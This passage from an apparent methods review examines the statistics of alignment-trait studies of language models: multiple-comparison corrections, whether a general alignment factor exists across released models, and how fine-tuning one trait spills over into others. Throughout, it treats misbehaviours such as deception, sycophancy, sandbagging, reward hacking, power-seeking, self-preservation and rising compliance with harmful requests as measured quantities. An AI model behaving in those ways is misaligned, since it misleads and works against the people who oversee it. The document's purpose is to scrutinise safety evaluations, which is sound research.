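A stricter cut-off requires a larger sample. The table applies the sample-size formula from the previous section with Bonferroni cut-offs, for 80 per cent power and perfectly reliable scores.

| Correlations tested | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.5 | True correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 30 | 14 |
| 5 | 125 | 42 | 19 |
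| 23 (one trait with all others) | 163 | 54 | 24 |
| 276 (all pairs of 24 traits) | 223 | 73 | 31 |

Testing 276 correlations instead of one requires only about two and a half times as many variants to keep the same power. But if a study has already trained its variants, its power drops sharply. With 24 variants, the power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 falls from 71 per cent when testing one planned correlation to 11 per cent when testing 276. If both trait tests have a reliability of 0.6, it falls from 29 per cent to 1 per cent.

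Benjamini-Hochberg loses less power when many traits really are related. If a fifth of the 276 pairs pass, the effective cut-off is about 0.01, the same as for five planned tests, and 42 variants are enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. If only one pair is truly related, the procedure is hardly more powerful than Bonferroni.

### The case against correcting

Some statisticians would not correct for multiple comparisons at all. They argue that two traits of the same model are unlikely to have a correlation of exactly zero, so it is more useful to estimate the size of all 276 correlations, with confidence intervals, than to list the significant ones. Correction also makes significance depend on how many other traits the researchers measured. A correlation of 0.5 across 24 variants is significant if they measured only two traits, but not if they measured 22 others as well, although the evidence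 about the first two is the same. In safety research, missing a real link between traits may also be worse than following up a false one.

The argument that the other tests are irrelevant holds only for a pair the researchers chose in advance. If they chose a pair because its correlation was the largest, the other 275 pairs helped determine which result they reported. Confidence intervals do not solve this, because about 14 of the 276 will miss the true value, and the misses are concentrated among the most striking estimates. If every true correlation were zero, all the intervals that excluded zero would be wrong.

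Both sides can accept a short list of hypotheses written down before the scores are in. Holm notes that his procedure can be limited to hypotheses that were of interest beforehand, and testing five planned correlations takes far fewer variants than testing all 276. However, researchers must not shorten the list after seeing the results. Chandrahas highlighted only the eight comparisons between neighbouring models but corrected for all 36 among the nine models, and three of the eight were not significant. In a trait study, researchers should also count correlations that they tried with another scoring rule or base model and did not report.

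Partial pooling adjusts the estimates instead of the cut-off. It treats the 276 true correlations as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. On Fisher's z scale, the sampling variance with 24 variants is 1/21, or 0.048. Suppose the 276 observed values of z average 0.10 and have a variance of 0.073. The estimated variance of the true correlations is then 0.073 − 0.048 = 0.025, so about 35 per cent of the observed variance (0.025/0.073) comes from differences between the true correlations. This is the reliability formula again, with pairs of traits in place of variants. An observed correlation of 0.56 is 0.63 on the z scale, which shrinks to 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.53 = 0.29. This converts back to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 0.49.

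If its assumptions hold, the pooled estimate already accounts for picking the largest correlation. But it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, and the assumptions are strong for a trait battery. The simple version treats all pairs alike, so it shrinks the correlation for an obvious pair, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, as if those traits were no more likely to be related than any others. It also ignores the dependence between correlations that share a trait, which makes the interval too narrow.

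### Replication on newly trained variants

A second study is the most convincing way to address these problems. Researchers can use the full battery to pick, say, five pairs of traits, then train new variants and test only those pairs. At a cut-off of 0.05/5, they need 42 new variants to detect a true correlation of 0.5, and they have to measure at most ten traits. Because they chose the pairs before training the new variants, selection does not bias the second set of correlations.

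The observed correlation is a poor basis for choosing the sample size of the second study. For a single pair, a study planned around an observed correlation of 0.56 would use 23 new variants, but one planned around the pooled estimate of 0.28 would use 98. If the true correlation is 0.28, a study with 23 variants would fail to replicate it three times out of four.

Splitting one set of variants into two stages saves training but loses power. With 73 variants, researchers could use 31 to choose five trait pairs and the other 42 to test them. If only one pair were related, with a true correlation of 0.5, they would find it a little under 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if they used all 73 variants at once with a Bonferroni correction.

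Testing the old variants on new prompts is a weaker check. If two unrelated traits happen to correlate at 0.5 in the true scores of 24 variants, they will correlate again on any good test of the same variants. Parikh's replication was this weaker kind of check. After seeing the first results, Parikh wrote six new conversations, registered predictions and then ran 58 models, 54 of which had been in the first study. Four of the six behaviours again differed significantly between developers, and chance alone would rarely produce more than one such difference. The differences therefore carry over to new situations, at least for these models, but the result is weak evidence about models the same developers have yet to release.

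Agreement between base models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hunter and colleagues highlight cases where fine-tuning towards a harmless trait raised a harmful one in all three of their base models. An effect with no consistent direction would be positive in all three one time in eight. Their battery offers about a hundred combinations of a harmless target and a harmful trait, so around 13 would do so by chance. The largest effects are much less likely to be due to chance, but the three models were trained on the same example answers, and a quirk in those answers could affect all three models. New variants should therefore use newly written training data as well as new seeds.

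## Do alignment traits share a general factor, or are there too few models to tell?

When most measured traits correlate with one another, they may share a cause, or general factor, such as an overall tendency to behave well or badly. Two studies from 2026 looked for a general factor in released language models. One found that a single dimension accounts for 60 per cent of the variance between models, and the other found that alignment tests correlate only weakly. Both results exceed what chance would produce, so a shortage of models is not the main reason they differ. Differences in the models and tests probably matter more.

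### Factors and shares of variance

Factor analysis treats each trait score as partly the product of a few unobserved variables, the factors. With a single factor f, a model's standardised score on trait j is

z_j = λ_j f + u_j

The loading λ_j is trait j's correlation with the factor, and u_j is the part of the trait that the factor doesn't explain, including measurement error. If the u terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between two traits is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 for deception and 0.8 for sycophancy would give a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the observed correlations.

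Both studies used a simpler related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of standardised traits that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to 1. The variance of that sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each standardised trait has a variance of 1, so 37 traits have a total variance of 37, and the component's share is its eigenvalue divided by 37. If every pair of k traits has the same positive correlation r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r. For 37 traits that correlate at 0.5, this gives 19, or 51 per cent of the variance.

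A share of 51 per cent means that one number per model, multiplied by each trait's loading, reproduces about half the variance in the table of scores. The calculation doesn't show whether that number reflects a real disposition or a bias in the judge that affects scores across traits.

### What noise alone produces

In an unlimited sample, 37 unrelated traits would have eigenvalues of exactly 1, and the first component would account for 2.7 per cent of the variance. With 24 models, it accounts for far more even if the traits are unrelated. Subtracting the averages leaves at most 23 independent directions in which 24 models can differ, so the total variance of 37 is split among 23 components, an average of 1.6 each. The first component is larger than this average because principal component analysis picks the direction in which chance has spread the models furthest apart.

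The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random-matrix theory, gives the approximate upper limit for eigenvalues of pure noise:

largest noise eigenvalue ≈ (1 + √(traits / models))²

| Traits | Models | Largest noise eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13 | 7.2 | 20% |
| 37 | 24 | 5.0 | 14% |
| 37 | 100 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 37 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 4% |

The law is exact only for very large tables. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) tests it on 500 simulated sets of noise and shows that eigenvalues stay closer to the predicted range with 40 variables than with 4. For 37 traits and 24 models, the largest eigenvalue produced by noise is typically about 4.6 and exceeds 5.4 about 5% of the time.

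Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the formula with a direct comparison. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a common version:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Shuffle the scores on each trait separately among the models, as in the permutation test of the largest correlation.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
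4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled data. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Horn simulated random data instead of shuffling, and used the average noise eigenvalue as the cut-off. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), the method has performed well in simulations, and an earlier review found that when it errs, it usually keeps too many factors.

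Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses "shadowing", in which one very large factor hides smaller ones. If the first factor explains 60 per cent of the variance, the others share only 40 per cent, but the cut-off comes from shuffled data in which the full 100 per cent is spread over noise. The second eigenvalue of the real data must therefore exceed a cut-off that is too high.

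### Two studies of released models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours. Their 904 scenarios put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user asks for help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer, then cites past fundraising success when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on a scale from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

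The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3 per cent of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 22.28, compared with a 95th percentile of 5.34 for random data. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, similar to general intelligence in people.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, analysed 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 public and internal evaluations covering topics such as deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy and harmful behaviour in text games. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, but when the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, 95 per cent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component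 accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent after shuffling.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI |
| Measures | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations |
| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.107 |
| First component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Noise | 95th percentile 14.4% | 95% range 15.3–20.8% |
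| Reliability | Alpha of 0.978 for all behaviours together | None reported |

So the studies point to a shared component but differ on its size. Jagadeesh and colleagues also interpret their result as evidence that alignment evaluations partly depend on shared tendencies.

Both papers list several supporting statistics, but these mostly restate the average correlation. Petrova and Burden cite Cronbach's alpha as evidence that the behaviours measure a common construct. For standardised scores, alpha depends only on the number of behaviours and their average correlation: 37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.98. It does not measure the reliability of any single behaviour.

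Jagadeesh and colleagues calculated the first component from all but one evaluation and used it to predict the one left out. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, well above the range of −0.098 to 0.097 for shuffled data. But if 33 evaluations all correlate with each other at 0.107, the average of any 32 will correlate at 0.29 with the last one. The prediction test therefore adds little to the original finding.

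### Chance, noisy scores and ceilings

Chance differences between samples of models are unlikely to explain the gap. If we treat the measures in each study as interchangeable and the models as independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the average correlation runs from 0.4 to 0.7 in the first study and from 0.04 to 0.3 in the second. Using a small number of models also inflates the first component's share of the variance, especially when correlations are weak. If every pair of 33 evaluations had a true correlation of 0.107, the first component would account for 13 per cent of the variance in an unlimited sample of models but about 23 per cent in a sample of 13. The 28.2 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate for language models in general.

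For unreliable scores alone to explain the whole gap, the OpenAI scores would need an average reliability of about 0.2, or less if Petrova and Burden's scores were not perfectly reliable. Some of the OpenAI evaluations must be more reliable than that. An average score on seven beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with a deception benchmark. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.2 would rarely correlate so highly.

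Noise may still account for part of the gap. The seven-trait average had a mean correlation of 0.25 with the other evaluations, compared with about 0.10 for a typical single evaluation. If many individual evaluations are unreliable, averaging them should raise the correlation by reducing noise, though the average may also correlate more because it covers more traits.

Ceiling effects similarly lower correlations, because a test on which every model scores well has little true variance left to correlate. In Petrova and Burden's results, five behaviours with average scores above 4.5, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and corrigibility, have an average loading of 0.44 on the first component, compared with 0.81 for the six hardest behaviours. The easy behaviours may belong to the general factor just as much, but these scenarios cannot show it. Ceilings therefore lowered the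 correlations in the study that found the stronger factor. They could have lowered them even more among OpenAI's models, but the correlation analysis does not list the scores needed to check.

Petrova and Burden treat self-preservation as an exception because it has the only negative loading, −0.113, and they suggest a tension with other aspects of alignment. With 24 models, however, the 95 per cent interval around that loading includes zero, running from about −0.49 to 0.30. So does the interval for the most negative correlation in the study, −0.26 between self-preservation and resisting harmful system prompts, which runs from −0.60 to 0.16. The direction is also confusing. Under the published rubric, a high self-preservation score means that a model accepts shutdown, so a negative loading would mean that better-behaved models accept it slightly less readily, which is the opposite of what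 the paper's text describes.

### One judge and one format

Petrova and Burden used one judge, one rating scale and mostly one method of writing scenarios. If a consistent bias towards certain models accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores for each behaviour, it would add 0.20 to every correlation.

They checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 favoured its own family by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same conversations. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than the rest, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated them 0.39 and 0.35 points higher, so Claude did not favour its own family. Claude's scores correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's, at 0.72 with Gemini's, and at 0.84 with average human ratings of 50 conversations. This agreement makes it unlikely that the general factor comes entirely from how the judge scores. But these correlations are across conversations,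 not models, and the three judges could share a preference for some style. A stronger test would have Claude score one behaviour in each pair and GPT-5.2 score the other, then recalculate the correlations between behaviours.

The choice of behaviours also affects the size of the factor. If a battery had 18 versions of one trait, correlated with each other at 0.9, and 19 unrelated traits, the first component would explain 44 per cent of the variance. Petrova and Burden's list includes deception, strategic deception and deception resistance, as well as privacy and privacy protection. The highest correlation, 0.936, is between deception and boundary erosion, in which the user gradually escalates towards an inappropriate request. Near-duplicates raise the first component's share of the variance, but they cannot explain why 36 of the 37 behaviours load positively.

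The OpenAI evaluations came from many sources and used different formats and graders. Tests of the same behaviour often correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. If differences in format can weaken the correlation between two tests of one trait, they can also weaken correlations between tests of different traits. Low correlations among these evaluations may therefore underestimate how closely the traits are related. When all the tests share a format, high correlations may instead overestimate the relationship.

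### The range of models

The difference in the range of models could explain the whole gap. Petrova and Burden's 24 models have average scores from 2.92 (Mistral Large 3) to 4.66 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet), with a standard deviation of 0.48. If OpenAI's models varied only about a third as much in the general factor, but just as much in everything specific to each behaviour, the average correlation would fall from 0.54 to about 0.11. This is plausible because GPT-5 mini and versions of GPT-5.2 appear in both studies, and Petrova and Burden scored them only a quarter of a point apart, at 4.28 and 4.53.

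Much of the wider range comes from differences between developers. In the published averages, these differences account for about 85 per cent of the variance in overall score, whereas 35 per cent would be expected if the models were assigned to developers at random. The 24 models may therefore provide little more information about the general factor than nine independent ones. Even with nine, noise would produce an eigenvalue of only about 10, so there is still clearly a general factor. But it may exist largely because companies that train carefully for honesty also train carefully for everything else. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could produce the pattern.

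Models also differ in general capability, which could raise many scores together. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, capability correlated at 0.72 with the general factor. If capability affects each behaviour only through that factor, the behaviours would still have an average correlation of about 0.36 among models of equal capability. When Jagadeesh and colleagues controlled for capability directly, using scores on science, mathematics and coding tests, the average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above the range for shuffled data. Capability explains part of the shared variance in both studies, but probably not all of it.

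The most informative next step would be to run Petrova and Burden's public scenarios on the 13 OpenAI models. If the average correlation fell to around 0.1, the range of models would be the main explanation for the difference. If it stayed near 0.5, the difference would come from the tests.

The existence of a first factor is more certain than the total number of factors. Petrova and Burden's second component has an eigenvalue of about 2.9, below the roughly 4 that ordinary parallel analysis would typically give for the second eigenvalue of random data. Judging by the published loadings, this threshold drops to somewhere between 2.5 and 3 after adjusting for the variance explained by the first component. The observed 2.9 falls within that range, so a second alignment factor is possible but not established.

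### Six factors in the behaviour of agents

A third study covers more models and examines reliability much more closely, though it measures working style instead of alignment. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,803 recorded runs of 80 models on tasks such as programming and web research. It calculated 318 features of each run, 211 from GPT-OSS-120B's labels of what the model was doing at every step and 107 from a word-counting program.

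They first removed the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A feature then had to pass three tests:

- Its split-half reliability within tasks had to be at least 0.7.
- Differences between models had to carry over from task to task, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- At least 10 per cent of its remaining variance had to lie between models.

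Only 79 features passed, 31 based on actions and 48 on language. Parallel analysis with 500 simulated data sets indicated two action factors, which Zhao and colleagues named planful and deliberate, and four language factors, which they named talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. The action factors accounted for 43 and 35 per cent of the variance in the action features, and the language factors for 28, 19, 17 and 7 per cent of the variance in the language features.

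These shares don't rule out a single general factor, because they depend on the rotation Zhao and colleagues chose, which makes each feature load mainly on one factor. Rotating a solution with two or more factors redistributes the variance among them without changing the correlations they reproduce. Their loadings imply that an unrotated first factor would explain about 70 per cent of the variance and the second about 8 per cent, close to Petrova and Burden's 60.2 and 7.8 per cent. The same data could be described as one dominant factor with a minor second one, or as two factors of similar size.

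The features also overlap by construction, which almost guarantees strong factors. Twenty of the 31 action features are based on planning or reasoning steps, for example their share of all steps or the chance that one follows another. The word categories are nested too, since articles and pronouns are both function words.

High reliability did not ensure that GPT-OSS-120B's labels were accurate. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement beyond chance was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. The planful factor is therefore a repeatable difference in how GPT-OSS-120B labels models' actions, but it may not match what people would call planning.

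Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out one type of task each time. Both action factors reappeared almost unchanged, so they do not depend on any one type of task. The number of language factors varied from three to six. Every repeat drew on the same pool of models, so the repeats are much weaker evidence about whether new models would show the same factors. Release date correlated with five of the six factors, most strongly with the responsible factor (−0.68), so part of the structure reflects changes between generations of models.

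### What carries over to variants of one base model

Variants of one base model share a developer, pretraining data and release date, so they lack the main differences that produce the factors in released models. Their general factor could be much weaker than among released models if each fine-tuning recipe targets one narrow behaviour, or stronger if some recipes cause emergent misalignment. The general factor's 60 per cent share among 24 commercial models is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for variants.

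The training experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues bears more directly on variants. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits. The resulting model beat one trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computing in 44 of 53 other evaluations. Training can therefore move many scores together even when those scores correlate weakly across released models. But the experiment compared two trained models, and its error bars reflect variation across test samples, not across repeated training runs. Hunter and colleagues' factor analysis of models pushed towards particular traits comes closer to studying a population of variants, since it keeps each base model separate.

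Detecting a single weak correlation would take hundreds of model variants, but detecting a general factor would take far fewer, because an average over 666 pairs of traits is much more precise. If 37 traits had an average true correlation of just 0.05, a study of 24 independent variants would detect it about 96 per cent of the time. Shared judge bias would show up just as easily and could be mistaken for a general factor, so the traits should have different judges and formats. Even then, 24 variants would be too few to show which traits belong to the factor, because each trait's loading is about as imprecise as a single correlation.

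## What can a study with one training run per trait say about spillover between traits?

One training run per trait is enough to show the broad pattern of spillover, but not to establish most of the individual effects. Hunter and colleagues mapped spillover this way for 24 traits in three models and published their code and data. Some of their conclusions hold up when checked with the tools described so far, but others depend on noise that nobody has yet measured.

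### The design

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Hunter and colleagues pushed the models towards each trait with a system prompt, with eight example answers in the prompt, with fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or with reinforcement learning. Two of the models could not be combined with all four methods in this design, which left 240 combinations of model, method and trait, each run once. Another 21 fine-tunes pushed models in the opposite direction on seven of the traits.

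After each run, they tested the model on all 24 traits, with at least 100 questions per trait (153 on average) and answers sampled at temperature 1.0. To calculate spillover, they converted the judge's ratings to a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100, then averaged them over the questions and subtracted the untouched model's average. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the ratings for single questions, so a spillover of 1 means a shift of one standard deviation. They dropped 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait had moved by less than 0.2.

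The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the spillover from fine-tuning, across all pairs of a trained trait and a measured trait.

| Forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same data | 0.71 |
| A system prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift (average effect of training towards other traits) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
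| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecast | 0.35 |
| Neutral fine-tuning of the same model | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own spillover | 0.24 |
| The mirrored effect (B on A to predict A on B) | 0.18 |

### Test noise, judge noise and seed noise

Variation across answers and questions adds little error. With 153 questions, the standard error of one spillover value is at most about 0.11, while the effects the paper highlights range from 0.56 to 1.10. The untouched model's score enters every value in its column of the spillover matrix, so an error of 0.08 in that score would shift the whole column, but only slightly.

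The judge is harder to assess. GPT-5.6-luna scored every answer, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored a sample of 1,200. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 overall and at between 0.69 and 0.95 for single traits. The overall figure overstates their agreement, because it includes differences between traits that any competent judge would notice. Even 0.69 would be good enough if the disagreements were random, since they would average out over 153 answers. But correlations across answers would hardly reveal a consistent bias for or against one variant.

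Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the same judge supplied the reward and rated the traits. If some feature of a response leads the judge to raise its ratings on several traits at once, the model can learn to produce that feature, and the higher ratings then appear as spillover.

Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times on neutral data, and only these runs show seed variance directly. Each of the three runs used a different dataset, so the differences between them combine the effects of seed and data. Pooling the three models gives six degrees of freedom per trait, so a 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. Runs that train a model strongly towards a trait may also vary more than neutral ones.

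*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) suggests that seeds change the size of an effect more easily than its direction. The study trained five models for each pairing of base model and dataset, changing only the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores for a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

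Agreement between base models also limits how large the noise can be. The fine-tuning matrices of two models correlate at 0.69 on average. If their errors are independent, two runs of the same model would correlate at least that strongly, so random error accounts for at most about 31 per cent of the variance in a matrix. This is reassuring for the matrix as a whole, but a single value could still be imprecise. The noise could have a standard deviation 0.56 times that of all the values, and a 95 per cent interval around one value would then extend more than one standard deviation of the values in each direction.

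Part of that agreement may come from the shared questions and judge, and from quirks in the shared example answers, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Hunter and colleagues tried to limit these quirks by scoring every reference answer on all the other traits and replacing questions that overlapped with more than one of them. Questions that overlapped with only one other trait could stay, and they acknowledge that their data never elicit a single trait cleanly.

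### 1,909 values from 83 runs

The comparison with human psychology uses 1,909 spillover values, one for each of the 23 untrained traits in each of 83 runs. These are the 62 runs, out of 72, in which fine-tuning towards a trait succeeded, plus 21 runs in the opposite direction. The 83 runs used only 30 different datasets, because each dataset was used to fine-tune up to three models.

Treating all the values as independent would give the correlation of 0.32 a 95 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.36. Counting each run as one observation would widen it to 0.11 to 0.50. The second interval is too wide if spillovers within a run vary independently, and too narrow if the shared datasets have a large effect. The three models separately give correlations of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32, but their agreement adds little evidence because they share both the forecast and the training data.

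A better test, which requires no new training, would shuffle the trait names in the human matrix, moving each trait's row and column together. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how often a mislabeled human matrix predicts spillover as well as the correctly labeled one.

Hunter and colleagues also report a higher correlation, 0.41, for the pairs of traits that are most strongly related in people. They computed it from 58 values across eight pairs. Even if those values were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.17 to 0.60, so the difference from 0.32 could easily be due to chance.

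### Is 0.32 half of what could be predicted?

Hunter and colleagues describe 0.32 as "roughly half the predictable signal" because the correlation between the models is only 0.69, and 0.32/0.69 is 0.46. This treats 0.69 as the highest correlation a forecast could reach.

Neuroscientists face the same question when they predict noisy brain scans, and they call the limit a noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected performance of the true model on noisy test data. For a correlation, the attenuation formula gives the ceiling as the square root of the data's reliability, since a perfect forecast has a reliability of 1. If the forecast is noisy too, the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *A task-general connectivity model reveals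 variation in convergence of cortical inputs* derives this ceiling for activity in the cerebellum.

Suppose that each model's matrix measures one common pattern with a reliability of 0.69. The correlation between two models' matrices can then reach √(0.69 × 0.69) = 0.69. The human forecast is a fixed table without sampling error, so its correlation with a model's matrix can reach √0.69 = 0.83. Dividing the forecast's observed correlation of 0.32 by 0.83 gives a corrected correlation of 0.39, or about 15 per cent of the variance in the common pattern, so "half" is an overestimate.

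The calculation behind the ceiling of 0.83 treats everything specific to one model as noise, which is reasonable here because the human forecast is the same for all three models. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent and that their matrices are equally reliable. Finally, it counts quirks of the shared training answers as part of the pattern, although they could not be predicted from human psychology. If such quirks made up a quarter of the common variance, the ceiling would fall to 0.72 and the corrected correlation would rise to 0.44.

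The human forecast is also limited because a correlation between two human traits has no direction, so the forecast always gives A's effect on B and B's effect on A the same value. The real effects are far from symmetric, with a correlation of only 0.18 between A's effect on B and B's effect on A. The best forecast that is both symmetric and the same for every model could reach a correlation of only about √((0.69 + 0.18)/2) = 0.66.

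| Type of forecast | Ceiling | 0.32 divided by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's equally noisy matrix | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Noise-free and the same for every model | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Noise-free, the same for every model, and symmetric | 0.66 | 0.48 |

So the original "half" is defensible as a statement about symmetric forecasts, though not for the reason given in the paper. But 0.39 is the better figure for judging whether human correlations predict how a model will generalise, because their failure to predict direction then counts against them.

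All of these ceilings are estimates. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* used the square root of test-retest reliability as its ceiling, and its forecasts exceeded that ceiling in 176 of 1,012 cases, partly because some of the reliability estimates were probably too low. The human forecast is also inexact, because Claude Opus 5.5 built it by assigning each trait loadings on six factors, and a second attempt might have produced a somewhat different table.

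### Can noise explain the lack of symmetry?

Measurement noise probably doesn't explain why the correlation between mirrored effects is only 0.18. Noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.18 if reliability were 0.36, and would shrink a correlation of 1 (perfect symmetry) that far if reliability were 0.18. The agreement between models implies a reliability of at least 0.69, so correcting for noise would raise the correlation to at most 0.26.

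Under reinforcement learning, the effect of training trait A on trait B correlates at 0.56 with the effect of training B on A. Spillover agrees less well between models under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning (0.63 against 0.71), so if noise were hiding symmetry in the fine-tuning results, it should have hidden it in the reinforcement learning results too. However, the judge supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. If the judge tends to link two traits, training on either one would raise the other, and the spillover would look symmetric.

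Some of the asymmetries are large. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the 0.60 predicted from human correlations. The same correlations predict an equal drop in honesty and humility after training for narcissism, but the drop was only 0.08. Each trait was trained only once, so this gap could change a lot if the runs were repeated.

### Three factors

Hunter and colleagues ran their factor analysis on 19 of the traits, using the mixed set of runs described earlier. Three factors account for about half the variance. The first includes narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user load in the opposite direction from punitiveness. The third combines honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

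The factors look very similar in the three models. Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two factors have proportional loadings, was at least 0.92 in every case, while the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 0.58. Shuffling simulates unrelated traits, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the similarity. This comparison does not rule out a pattern in the shared examples or in the judge's ratings, which would also appear in all three models.

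Sycophancy and power-seeking, the example pair used throughout, have loadings of 0.73 and 0.81 on the first factor, which alone implies a correlation of about 0.59. With 80 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval around this correlation would be 0.43 to 0.72. But the 73 to 89 runs per model include up to four towards the same trait, so they may not all be independent. If there were effectively only 24 independent runs, the interval would be 0.25 to 0.80. The two traits seem to rise together under this mixture of methods, but how strongly is uncertain.

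With only the fine-tunes that each target one of the 19 traits (14 to 18 per model), parallel analysis supports one or two factors instead of three. There may be too few runs to detect the third factor, or it may depend on the other methods. Self-preservation, which benign training raised more often than any other harmful trait, has almost no loading on any of the three factors.

### Drift

Some of the spillover has little to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" to mean the average effect on one trait of training towards all the others. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the average fine-tune raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. One of the paper's more worrying results is that fine-tuning for cooperation raised harmful compliance by 0.84 on average over the three models, and fine-tuning for appetite for risk raised it by 0.65. If the other two models drift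 as much as Qwen3.5-9B, most of both increases would have appeared whichever trait was trained.

One explanation is that fine-tuning partly undoes a model's earlier training as an assistant. Across traits, the drift of Qwen3.5-9B correlates at 0.88 with its pretrained version's score minus its own score before fine-tuning. Both quantities subtract this same baseline score, which inflates the correlation slightly, but it is still 0.72 after controlling for the baseline.

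Which model wrote the training answers may matter as well. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers from three other models. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 with Qwen3-8B and 0.71 with GPT-4.1-mini, but the 0.38 with Nemotron could easily be chance. Since one model wrote most of the examples in the main study, all three trained models may have drifted towards it.

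Drift correlates with spillover at 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variance in spillover (0.58² = 0.34). Subtracting drift would raise some of the other correlations and lower others. The table is based on the assumptions that drift is identical in the three models and unrelated to the human forecast.

| Correlation | As reported | After subtracting drift |
|---|---|---|
| Between two models | 0.69 | 0.53 |
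| With the human forecast | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Between mirrored effects | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Agreement between models falls because shared drift contributed to it. The other two figures rise because drift was adding noise to them. Drift depends only on the trait being measured, so it differs between A's effect on B and B's effect on A, and it breaks the symmetry between them even if everything else is symmetric. Real models do not drift identically, so agreement between them would probably fall less.

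Drift affects trait correlations when some variants of a base model drift further than others, but not when it is the same in every variant. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, shifted by an average of +0.72 on claims of sentience and −0.99 on care for the user. If the amount of drift varied between runs with a standard deviation of half its average, and the two traits otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would correlate at −0.41. The factor analysis centres each method's runs on their average, which removes constant drift but not differences in drift between runs. To remove those differences, researchers would have to estimate how far each run had moved along the drift profile and subtract that amount.

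Neutral fine-tuning, the alternative baseline to drift, raised harmful compliance in Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.15, compared with 0.56 for drift. The 24 targets include spitefulness, narcissism and punitiveness, so they are hardly neutral on average, and drift probably contains some real spillover shared by many targets. The neutral baseline is also noisier because it averages three runs per model, while drift averages about twenty. This may partly explain why the neutral baseline predicts spillover at only 0.34.

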